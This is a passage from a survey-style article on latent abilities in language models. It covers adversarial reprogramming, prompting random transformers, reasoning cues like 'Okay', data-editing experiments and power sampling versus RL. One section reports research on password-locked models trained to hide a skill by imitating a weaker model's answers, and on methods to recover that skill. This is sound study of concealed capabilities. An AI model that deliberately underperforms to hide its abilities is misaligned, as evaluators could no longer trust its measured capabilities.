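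An unreasonable prompt is easy to recognise in English, but much harder to recognise when a computer has searched for an input that works. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made six networks trained to label photographs do other tasks without changing their weights. For one task, they placed a small picture of one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and adjusted the surrounding pixels until the network's first ten labels gave the count. "White shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. Using the same frame of pixels for every picture, the networks counted squares with 97.6% to 99.99% accuracy. With other frames, they read handwritten digits they hadn't seen with 95% to 97.5% accuracy and sorted tiny colour photographs into ten classes with 59% to 69% accuracy. Scrambling the pixels of the digits made almost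 no difference, so the networks weren't relying on any resemblance between digits and photographs.

On the "right prompt" definition, a photograph labeller has a latent ability to count squares, at least if a frame of pixels around the input counts as a prompt. The network does contribute something, since Elsayed and colleagues point out that in a purely linear model a frame could only favour some labels over others, and could not change how the model processed the picture. But the frame for reading digits has roughly 266,000 adjustable numbers, tuned over 60,000 training steps. A linear classifier with only 7,850 reads about nine digits in ten, so the frame has enough capacity to encode most of the ability to read digits itself.

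Elsayed and colleagues also tried untrained versions of the six networks. Five read digits with only 10% to 45% accuracy, where chance is 10%, and one reached 93%. This seemed to show that training on photographs had given the networks something the frames could use, though the researchers suggested that badly scaled random weights might explain the low scores instead. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, showed that scaling was much of the problem. With suitable starting values for the layers that rescale signals inside the network, all six untrained networks could read digits almost as well as the trained ones had. Englert and Lazić also proved that training certain small networks on certain data can make reprogramming fail completely. So being able to reprogram a network is poor evidence that its training taught it anything.

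Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, take this to its limit. They use a transformer with one attention layer and random weights, and steer it with a *soft prompt*, a list of vectors that goes into the network where the words would go but needn't correspond to any words. For any function in a broad class, they construct a soft prompt that makes the untrained network approximate it. The prompt encodes n sample inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the function's values y₁, …, yₙ at those inputs. For a new input x, the network's output is close to

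(K₁y₁ + … + Kₙyₙ) / (K₁ + … + Kₙ), where Kᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

This is an average of the stored values that gives the most weight to the samples nearest to x, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention already weights earlier tokens by how well they match the current one, so the prompt only has to make that weighting follow the formula. The network interpolates in a table that the prompt supplies. That table has to be long because, for functions that vary in ten independent directions, halving the guaranteed error takes roughly 64 times as many samples, even for the smoothest functions Hsu and Lai consider.

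The result is a version of the universal approximation theorem in which the prompt varies instead of the weights. So if an ability counts as present whenever some input can elicit it, almost every ability counts as present, even in a network that has learned nothing.

### Getting it right after a little training

One response, in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), is to call an ability latent if prompting or steering (changing a model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. The paper also requires performance well above a baseline that survives small changes of wording, which excludes UNIFORM. But whether an aid is a prompt or training is a poor guide to how much it adds. Hsu and Lai's soft prompt contains the whole function. Fine-tuning, or further training, on a single example counts as training even though the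 example usually contains very little.

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model with its own abilities. But they accept that if fine-tuning succeeds with very little computation compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

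What counts as "little" must be judged against the task as well as the model. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, the random networks generally needed training in both outer layers to reach perfect accuracy, and for modular addition those layers have more than enough capacity to store every answer.

### A usable criterion

These cases suggest defining an ability as latent in a model if some aid reliably brings it out, and that aid is small compared with the task, the same for all inputs, and effective on inputs that were not used to find it.

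Requiring the same aid for all inputs excludes prompts that contain the answer. It also excludes best-of-k scoring with an answer key, because the key supplies new information on each problem. Testing on unseen inputs excludes stored answers and lucky selections. Gröger and colleagues make a similar distinction. They add the same shift to a model's activations for every input, and say that the shift "actualizes" an ability if it works on inputs the training never included. If the gain holds only for the training items, they call it memorised.

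The dictionary, the pixel frame and the soft prompt all meet these two conditions, so the limit on size has to exclude them. Gröger and colleagues provide another such case. They trained models on arbitrary rules, such as a cipher that replaces the first letter of a word according to a secret key. Pretraining can't have taught the key, yet a constant shift learned such rules as well as a standard fine-tuning method did. A key that pairs each letter of the alphabet with another takes only 88 bits, which a shift made of thousands of numbers can easily store. The ability to apply a key was latent in the model, but the shift had to supply the key itself.

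Counting bits gives a rough comparison between an aid and a task. The two opening tokens that Wang and colleagues fixed for a base model carry at most about 33 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. That is enough for three AIME answers, so the tokens can't have contained the answers to the 180 extra problems that the model solved with them. A dictionary of 20,000 words, even at 20 bits a word, holds 400,000 bits. There is no natural cut-off between these figures, so it may be more useful to report the size of the aid next to the gain than to give a yes or no answer on whether the ability was already present.

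Counting the bits in an aid misses any computation the aid adds. The prompt "Work through it step by step" is very short, but it may give the model hundreds more passes through its layers. An ability that appears only with those extra passes is latent relative to a given amount of computation, and anyone who claims it should state that amount. An instruction to use a calculator is also short, but the calculator is part of the aid, so its program counts towards the aid's size.

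### Competence, performance and trying

The idea that a system can have an ability without showing it long predates language models. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the speaker's actual use of it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with a student who performs well without competence by cheating, and a knowledgeable student who fails because of anxiety. It argues that researchers almost always use the distinction to discount language models' successes, and hardly ever to question whether their failures show a lack of competence.

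A failed test may not show that a model lacks an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of testing whether a base model can keep track of another person's false belief. The model may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still assign the probabilities expected of a model that can track the belief. Comparisons with people can also be uneven, since people often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

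But researchers can also misuse the distinction between competence and performance. Psychologists have independent reasons to think that anxiety can keep students from showing what they know. If a researcher can attribute any failure of a model to performance without such reasons, no test will ever show that the model lacks competence. Even in linguistics, where the term "competence" comes from, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) finds that whether language models can provide any evidence about competence depends on disputed theoretical assumptions.

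Harding and Sharadin's proposal makes the distinction testable. They identify a model with the function that turns tokens into scores, and treat the prompt and the sampling method as background conditions, like the lighting when someone inspects a vase. They think most practitioners assume that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. They object that success can be a coincidence. Someone may separate Ming vases from forgeries perfectly because they have memorised those particular vases, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition.

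So they add a condition about trying. On their account, a model can do a task if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds *whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task*. They don't assume that a model has intentions. To check for an attempt, an evaluator changes the input and observes the output. A model that is really adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model ordered to output 57 fails the check because its answer stays at 57 when the sum changes. The evaluator discards outputs that aren't attempts and scores the rest, and should be wary if few are left.

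On this analysis, a model can fail either by not attempting the right task or by attempting it unsuccessfully. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in a prompt can work by getting a model to attempt the right task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. An almost correct product in long multiplication looks like a failed attempt, so a prompt that only clarifies the task is unlikely to fix it.

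Harding and Sharadin also discuss a counterexample, a model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt can get it to try to write any. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Philosophers have long raised similar cases about people, and Harding and Sharadin say they could borrow a fix, requiring that the model be reasonably likely to do whatever leads to success. They also concede that behaviour alone can't distinguish two procedures that always give the same outputs.

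The dictionary poses a bigger problem for the elicitation debate. A model that translates with a dictionary in its prompt changes its answer when the word changes but not when the request is reworded, so it counts as trying to translate and succeeding. The same is true of the photograph labeller when it counts squares. The condition about trying excludes prompts from which a model merely copies the answer, but not prompts that supply the skill. Harding and Sharadin do say that when the scaffolding around a model becomes especially complex, it is appropriate to treat the combination as a new model. A model with a dictionary would then be a different system with its own abilities. That seems right, but it requires a way to decide how much scaffolding is too much, which is again a question about the size of the aid.

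### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

A method for finding latent abilities is hard to check without knowing which abilities a model has, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide known ones. For a programming task, they first trained Deepseek-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, to be better at the task. They then trained it to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, when it didn't. Without the password it programmed about as badly as the small model, but the skill was still in its weights. They did the same for mathematics problems, finding errors in code, and multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password.

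Fine-tuning on good examples was very effective at recovering hidden performance. On the three tasks that require a long written answer, a single example was often enough to recover most of it, and 512 examples were not much better than 4. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little information to learn from. Training on examples from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and a model with different passwords for different subjects usually recovered in all of them after training on one.

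These recoveries meet the criterion for a latent ability, because a model cannot learn to program from one solved problem. In two of the four tasks, performance even rose slightly when the researchers trained the locked model on more poor answers like those it was already giving.

Other methods did worse. Trained on examples from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked model surpassed Llama 7B but stayed below its own hidden level, no matter how many examples it had. RL without any examples recovered most of the skill in programming and in finding errors. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so closely that it rarely got anything right, so there was little to reward. When Greenblatt and colleagues started from a model that, like UNIFORM, produced random tokens, RL made no progress. The mathematical ability was certainly there, so a method's failure to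 find an ability is weak evidence that it is absent.

How easily a skill can be unlocked also depends on how the model learned to hide it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small networks on a toy task. Models that had learned to hide the skill from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had first learned the skill and then learned to hide it.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that natural hidden abilities may be harder to find. A password is a simple switch, while a real model may fail for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained the strong behaviour specially, which may have made it easier to recover, and the weak answers were imitations of strong ones, which gave RL a starting point. Because these conditions make recovery easier, a method that fails on locked models probably can't be trusted on ordinary ones,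 and one that succeeds may still miss natural abilities.

A more important difference for reasoning is that a locked model has already been trained on the whole task, so the tester only has to undo the block. A base model that fails at long multiplication or a competition problem may have learned the separate steps but never combined them. Experiments with passwords show that a tiny aid can restore a skill the model has already learned, but they don't test whether such an aid can get a model to combine steps it has only learned separately.

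## Opening words that call up reasoning, and the training data behind them

Each token a language model writes depends on the prompt and on what the model has already written, so a bad start can spoil an answer that the model could have got right. Wang and colleagues, whose experiment with two fixed tokens was described earlier, give the example of a problem that asks how many students attend a school if 834 of them, two-thirds of the total, take music. When the open base model Olmo-3-7B started its reply with "Answer", it immediately gave 1,002. When it started with a blank line and "Okay", it worked through the problem in 335 tokens and got the correct total, 1,251.

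The probability of a whole reply is a product of two factors. If x is the prompt, c the opening words and y everything after them, then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

The first factor is the chance that the model opens with c, and the second is the chance of a given continuation after that opening. A model can continue well from a good opening and still fail often because it rarely picks one. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Olmo-3-7B opened 29% of its replies with a blank line and got 72% of those right. It opened 56% with a single line break, often followed by "Answer" or "Problem", and got 25% of those right. Its overall score, including the remaining replies, was about 42%.

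On the 340 problems where the model sometimes opened with a blank line and sometimes did not, the replies with the blank line were right 47 percentage points more often, so the gap is not just a result of easier problems attracting better openings. An experimenter can test the opening's effect directly by writing it for the model and letting the model continue, which researchers call prefilling. The opening then no longer depends on the problem, so any difference in accuracy comes from the opening itself.

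### Earlier ways to get written steps

The earliest methods changed the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) put worked solutions before the question, and models then wrote out their own steps. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) replaced the worked solutions with the instruction "Let's think step by step". The instruction is a cleaner test of what the model could already do, because a worked solution can teach a method.

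In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou (2024) kept the prompt unchanged and varied the first token of the reply. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. Wang and Zhou also started replies from less likely first tokens, and some of these led to step-by-step solutions that greedy decoding had missed. Their method tries several first tokens on every problem and must then select among the replies, whereas the two-token experiment uses the same opening for every problem.

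### Finding an opening without an answer key

The search for that opening begins with the model's own habits. A beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most likely, lists 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model tends to write on 30 training problems. The model then answers each problem 16 times from each opening. For each problem and opening, Wang and colleagues compute the entropy of the answers,

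H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the 16 replies that gave answer a. If all 16 agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers it is 1, and if they all differ it is 4. The opening with the lowest average entropy wins.

Agreement is only a stand-in for accuracy, since a model can be consistently wrong, but it worked well here. Wang and colleagues tested 500 openings on MATH-500 and scored them against the correct answers, and the opening their search had chosen came eighth, 1.1 points behind the best. For Olmo-3-7B, the search chose a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". (The full stop is there because the prompt's last sentence lacks one.) The average entropy with this opening was 0.44, compared with 1.46 when the model chose its own openings. For Qwen3-14B, a larger base model, the search chose "Alright" and a comma. Choosing one of 20 openings to use on every problem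 supplies less than five bits of information.

Parts of the cue worked almost as well as the whole. On MATH-500, the blank line alone scored 76.6% and "Okay" alone scored 74.9%, while random tokens scored 27% to 47%. Wang and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that improves prompts with a second language model and an answer key, to write an opening for Olmo-3-7B. The resulting sentence, about analysing the problem carefully, scored 67%, against 78% for the cue.

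### How much of the RL gain the cue recovers

Wang and colleagues compared each base model with a version trained from it by RL, with no imitation stage in between. For Olmo they used the version its developers released, and for Qwen they trained their own for 300 steps on competition problems. The figures are the percentage of single replies that were correct.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | With cue | After RL | Qwen3-14B, no cue | With cue | After RL |
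|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| AMC 2023 (harder competition) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 (harder still) | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

For Qwen3-14B, the cue matches RL on all the mathematics tests but slightly hurts programming. For Olmo-3-7B, it matches RL on MATH-500 and programming but recovers only about half of RL's gain on AIME 2024. The RL used in this comparison is also fairly simple. The fully post-trained versions of Olmo-3-7B score 92% and 96% on MATH-500, far above the 78% reached with the cue, and adding the cue to them barely changes their scores.

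The cue mostly makes the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Given 16 attempts per problem, Olmo-3-7B solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once without the cue and 95.4% with it. On AIME 2024, it solved 52% without the cue and 57% with it, while the RL version solved 69%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the RL version's lead over the cued model could be partly chance, but a lead is what one would expect if RL adds something on hard problems that an opening can't.

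On easier problems, RL seems to have done little except change the opening. It raised the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues also compared the base and RL models' next-token predictions on the same partial replies. The predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar afterwards.

A swap between the two Olmo models supports this more directly. One model wrote the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other wrote the rest. When the RL model opened and the base model continued, the pair solved 77.7% of MATH-500, against 75.1% for the RL model alone. When the base model opened and the RL model continued, they solved 43.7%, slightly above the base model's 41.7%. Given the same opening, the base model's continuations were therefore about as accurate as the RL model's.

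Wang and colleagues also trained with the cue already in place. Before any training, the cued models matched the accuracy that ordinary RL reached after about 100 steps for Olmo and 50 for Qwen3-14B, and further training added little. Editing one weight matrix in the last layer, with no RL or prefilled cue, made the model write the cue itself about 95% of the time and gave nearly the same accuracy.

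### Whether longer answers explain the gain

The cue lengthened Olmo-3-7B's average reply from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. More written steps mean more computation, so the gain might come from length alone.

Some openings led to replies about twice as long as the cue's but scored lower than the model with no cue. All ten random openings also lengthened replies, without much benefit. Wang and colleagues then cut off every reply at the same length and counted it as correct only if the answer had appeared by then. The cue was ahead from 1,000 tokens onwards and matched the RL model's accuracy with about half as many tokens.

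Without the cue, Olmo-3-7B has to answer nine times, using 6.7 times as many tokens, for its most common answer to do as well as a single reply with the cue. Longer replies may still be necessary for the gain, since the cue works by getting the model to write out its reasoning. But length is not sufficient, and the kind of text matters more.

The cue also has to come early. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave about 70% accuracy on MATH-500, against 38% with no insertion. Inserting it at the start of any of the third to sixth paragraphs gave only 23% to 30%. By then the model is usually already writing another kind of document, such as a short answer or a restatement of the problem.

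### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

A blank line and "Okay" contain no mathematical information, so their effect must come from what followed them in training. Unusually, Olmo 3's developers published the training data and intermediate versions of the model as well as the finished weights. The mid-training data includes nearly 150,000 synthetic reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions that other language models wrote, and 83% of them begin with "Okay".

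A correlation like this doesn't show that the traces gave the word its effect, so Wang and colleagues edited the data and repeated part of the training. They started from the Olmo-3-7B checkpoint at the end of ordinary pretraining and ran 10 billion tokens of mid-training, a tenth of the original amount. One run used the original text. In the second, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In the third, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay" in a large set of short questions and answers. All three runs used the same document order and random seed. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, when the reply begins with a blank line and the word shown.

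| Opening | Original data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Okay" also introduces short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

The model trained on the original data followed "Chicken" with an invented problem about chicken nuggets. After the edit, the same opening led to a worked solution of the problem in the prompt. The model still used the word normally elsewhere, completing "A chicken is a" with "bird". The third run made the opposite change for "Okay", and the model then followed that opening with an unrelated question and answer.

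Accuracy with no fixed opening also rose by about 10 points after the first edit, compared with 35 points for "Chicken". The edit therefore changed more than the meaning of one word, and Wang and colleagues could not establish why. The effect also held in a full mid-training run of 100 billion tokens, where "Chicken" scored 76.9% and "Okay" 75.1%. In SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model, changing fewer than 1,500 openings in 2 billion tokens raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%, though "Okay" still did better, at 19%.

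They did the same to an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose", a children's game, in the mid-training data. They then put either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt and left the model to choose its own opening. The score on MATH-500 rose from 6% to 17% with the nonsense instruction and from 12% to 15% with the normal one. These scores are low, but they suggest that the famous 2022 instruction may work partly because of the text that surrounds the phrase in training data, and not only because the model follows its meaning.

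Simple association doesn't fully explain the effect, however. "Okay" still worked after Wang and colleagues removed it from the mid-training data. They also found that it already improved Olmo-3-7B's accuracy at the end of ordinary pretraining, and that its advantage grew during mid-training. "Hmm" opens only 13 of the synthetic traces, yet it worked about as well as "Okay". Ordinary text presumably contains many examples of people thinking aloud after words like these, and mid-training may have strengthened a link that was already there.

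### What the cue exposed

The edits show where the trigger came from, but not where the skill came from. After the first edit, "Chicken" and "Okay" led to equally good solutions, so the skill did not depend on which word triggered it. The unedited model's scores are better evidence about the skill. With the same two-token cue and the same length limit, it scored 32% on MATH-500 right after 10 billion tokens of mid-training and 75% right after 100 billion. Some of the difference may be because the shorter run stopped while the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, was still high. Even so, the cue exposed far more skill in the model that had seen more of this data.

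The cue is good evidence for the elicitation view's premises of non-use and light aid. It is very short, stays the same for every problem, and works on problems that were not used in the search, so it meets the criterion for exposing a latent ability. But that ability came partly from text that developers had selected or generated to teach reasoning. Some of the traces came from models such as QwQ and Gemini, whose developers had already trained them to reason at length. Olmo's base model could therefore do without RL of its own partly because it had imitated models trained in this way.

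This also limits how far the result generalises. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from 2024. Without examples in the prompt, 94% of its replies contained no answer that a program could extract. With worked examples it got about 19% of MATH-500 right, and every cue they tried lowered that. They suggest that this may depend on how the reasoning text in a model's training data was structured, and that cues may work especially well where many worked solutions open with similar words. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers had continued its pretraining on mathematical text, already wrote out solutions without a cue, and the best cue added only two or three points.

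Base models trained on a lot of reasoning data are becoming normal. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mid-training mix designed to "jump-start reasoning". *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on another open model, describes a mid-training stage of 1,150 billion tokens, about 80% of them synthetic. For hard questions, its developers had other open models write several different solutions each. So when a recent base model does well with a light prompt, it is worth checking what its developers put in the last stage of pretraining before attributing the result to general text.

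### Which pretraining documents support reasoning

General text does contribute something. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) traced the answers of two Cohere models to the training documents that influenced them. The models have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and are older and weaker than Olmo 3. Each answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, such as two-step arithmetic or finding the slope of a line through two points.

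The direct way to find out how much a document matters is to remove it and train the model again, which is far too expensive. Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate the result from the finished model:

influence of document d ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here f is the log-probability that the model gives to its answer, and ∇f is the direction of weight change that would raise it. L(d) is the model's loss on the document, so −∇L(d) is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. H is the curvature of the training loss around the current weights, and dividing by it accounts for some weights being harder to move than others. The score is high when training on the document would make the answer more likely.

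"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" scored 5 million pretraining documents by how much they influenced two models' answers to each question. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7% and zero, although many of the answers to individual arithmetic steps did appear elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Documents that show how to compute a slope, in code or in a formula, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Code was heavily over-represented among the influential documents.

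This fits the elicitation view's premise that pretraining leaves reusable procedures, and it suggests that they come from many texts that show the same kind of working. The method is indirect and relies on a chain of approximations. The sample was also only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so it may have missed the documents that mattered most for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the influential documents were so clearly relevant. The questions were also very easy, and a document's influence carried over only between questions of the same type. Nothing in these results suggests that general text teaches a model to plan a long solution.

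### Adding reasoning data early

It matters whether developers add reasoning data during pretraining or only afterward. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. Reasoning text made up 20% of the data for some models and none of it for the baseline. All the models then received the same fine-tuning on reasoning examples, followed by RL. The baseline never caught up, and the gap on expert-level tests widened to 19% by the end.

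The comparison somewhat favours early data, which came to 200 billion tokens. The later fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples of at most 32,000 tokens each, so its total was at most about 150 billion tokens and probably much less. But Akter and colleagues report that adding more mixed-quality examples during fine-tuning didn't help. They also found that some high-quality data made almost no difference when they tested the model straight after pretraining, but added 4% after fine-tuning. Testing only the base model would have missed this kind of latent ability.

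Too much reasoning data in pretraining can make a model worse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained very small models (150 million parameters) on 10 billion tokens of mathematical web text mixed with worked solutions. They measured the loss on grade-school problems, which is lower when the model assigns the correct solutions higher probability. The loss was 1.79 with no worked solutions, 1.61 when they made up 10% or 20% of the data, and 1.77 at 50%. With worked solutions alone it was 7.51, probably because the model was trained on the same 277 million tokens about 36 times and memorised them. Adding the solutions later in training, with the total amount held fixed, raised the loss.

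Huang and colleagues explain the balance with an artificial task in which a model follows a chain of relations between people or objects. In training, the model saw every relation on its own but only some of them in worked chains. The researchers then tested it on chains that included relations it had seen only on their own. Training on a mixture of single relations and worked chains gave better results than training on either alone, and longer chains required a larger share of single relations. So the worked chains taught the model to combine relations it had never seen combined, provided it had also learned each of them on its own.

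These measurements precede any post-training, and Huang and colleagues did not test how the mixture affects later RL. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that mid-training can prepare a model for RL even when the model generates the extra data itself, by solving each question under several different prompts. If that holds widely, developers may get some of the benefit without a stronger model's traces.

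### How pretraining, mid-training and RL depend on each other

Researchers can't easily separate these stages in ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what is in the training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models of 100 million parameters entirely on generated word problems. Each problem has a known number of arithmetic operations and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A reply counts as correct only if every step and the answer are right.

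In one experiment, pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in a second. RL then covered both settings at all lengths. When the second setting made up none of the pretraining data, or 0.1% of it, RL failed to carry the longer reasoning over to that setting. When it made up 1%, RL succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The password experiments could not test this case, in which the model had learned long chains in one setting and the basic steps in another, but had never learned to put them together.

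Mid-training helped as well. Zhang and colleagues took models that had only seen problems of up to 10 operations and gave them a fixed amount of further computation, split in different ways between mid-training and RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations. On problems of about that length, mostly mid-training with a little RL worked best. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, which none of the models had trained on, heavier RL did better, but RL after some mid-training still beat RL alone by 10.8%.

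In these small models, RL could combine skills that pretraining had left separate, but only if the models already had at least a trace of each. This gives some support to both views, since pretraining supplied the skills and further training combined them. The RL in the first experiment used 200,000 problems, half of them in the rarely seen setting, which is far more help than two fixed tokens. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a prompt could have produced the same combination without RL.

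## Sampling the same model differently

Fixing two opening tokens raised a base model's scores because some openings lead to much better text than others. A more general approach changes how a program turns the model's probabilities into an answer, without changing the prompt or fixing the opening. The weights stay the same or change only by random noise.

### Sharpening whole answers

Suppose a model can give three complete answers to a question, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Ordinary sampling returns the likeliest one 40% of the time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose *power sampling*, which draws each whole answer with probability proportional to

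p(answer)^α

For α = 4, the three powers are 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary sampling, and a very large α almost always returns the most likely answer.

Accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 61% if the most likely answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 19% if one of the others is. Power sampling therefore helps only when the model's most probable text also tends to be right. Karan and Du found that this holds often enough to raise average scores. They got the best results at α = 4, although scores were fairly stable for any α above 2.

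The usual way to make a model's output less random is to lower the *temperature*. At each step, the program raises the probability of every possible next token to the power α, rescales the results to sum to 1, and samples a token. The temperature is 1/α, so α = 4 means a temperature of 0.25. Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time, which can give very different results from sharpening the distribution over whole answers.

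Karan and Du illustrate the difference with two-token answers. In a version of their example that uses the probabilities above, the likeliest answer is "ab" (0.4), and the others are "ba" and "bb" (0.3 each). The first token is therefore "a" with probability 0.4 and "b" with probability 0.6. At a temperature of 0.25, these tokens are weighted by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so "a" comes up only 16% of the time, while "ba" and "bb" each come up 42% of the time. Low temperature makes the likeliest answer rarer than it is under ordinary sampling because it favors "b" as the likelier first token, even though the probability of "b" is split between two answers. Power sampling with the same α returns "ab" 61% of the time.

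### Drawing from the sharpened distribution

Computing these probabilities exactly would require adding up p^α over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰⁰⁰ texts of 600 tokens. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that compares only two candidates at a time. The sum cancels out in the ratio of their probabilities.

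1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far and keeps everything before it. The model rewrites the rest, up to the end of the current block.
3. The program replaces the old text with the new one with probability

   min(1, [p(new)^α / p(old)^α] × [q(old) / q(new)])

   where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that text.
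4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block, and the program repeats the process until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The q terms correct for the rewriting step's own bias towards certain texts. Because that step already raises each token's probability to the power α, most of the formula cancels. What remains is a comparison of how certain the model was along each text. For every rewritten token, the program computes

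Z = Σ p(v)^α

over all possible next tokens v. Z is 1 when the model gives one token all the probability, and close to 0 when it spreads the probability widely. The program multiplies the Z values along each text and accepts the new text with probability equal to the ratio of the two products, or always if the ratio is above 1.

In the two-token example, Z for the second token is 1 after "a" and 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125 after "b". The program always accepts a change from a "b" text to "ab", but accepts the reverse only one time in eight. With enough attempts, this raises the share of "ab" from 16% to 61%. The procedure uses no answer key and returns one answer per problem, so its scores don't have the weaknesses of pass@k.

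### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with versions of the same models that had been trained with GRPO, a standard RL algorithm, on problems from the same collection as MATH-500. GPQA here means GPQA Diamond, the 198 highest-quality questions from a larger multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
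|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
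| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling scores within four points of RL on mathematics and higher than RL on programming. The programming comparison is somewhat unfair to RL, because the RL models were trained only on mathematics, and the 3.6-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B amounts to six programs out of 164. Power sampling's largest lead over RL is 59.8 points, on programming with Phi-3.5-mini. Of that lead, 51.9 points are power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling, and the other 7.9 are the amount by which RL lowered the model's programming score.

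Low temperature, which takes no extra computation, accounts for 63% of power sampling's gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B and 77% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. To get the rest, power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling when answers are 679 tokens long, its average on MATH-500. The total grows with the square of the answer length, so the factor would be about 88 for answers ten times as long. The base model's answers already averaged 600 tokens and the RL version's 671, so longer answers don't explain the gain.
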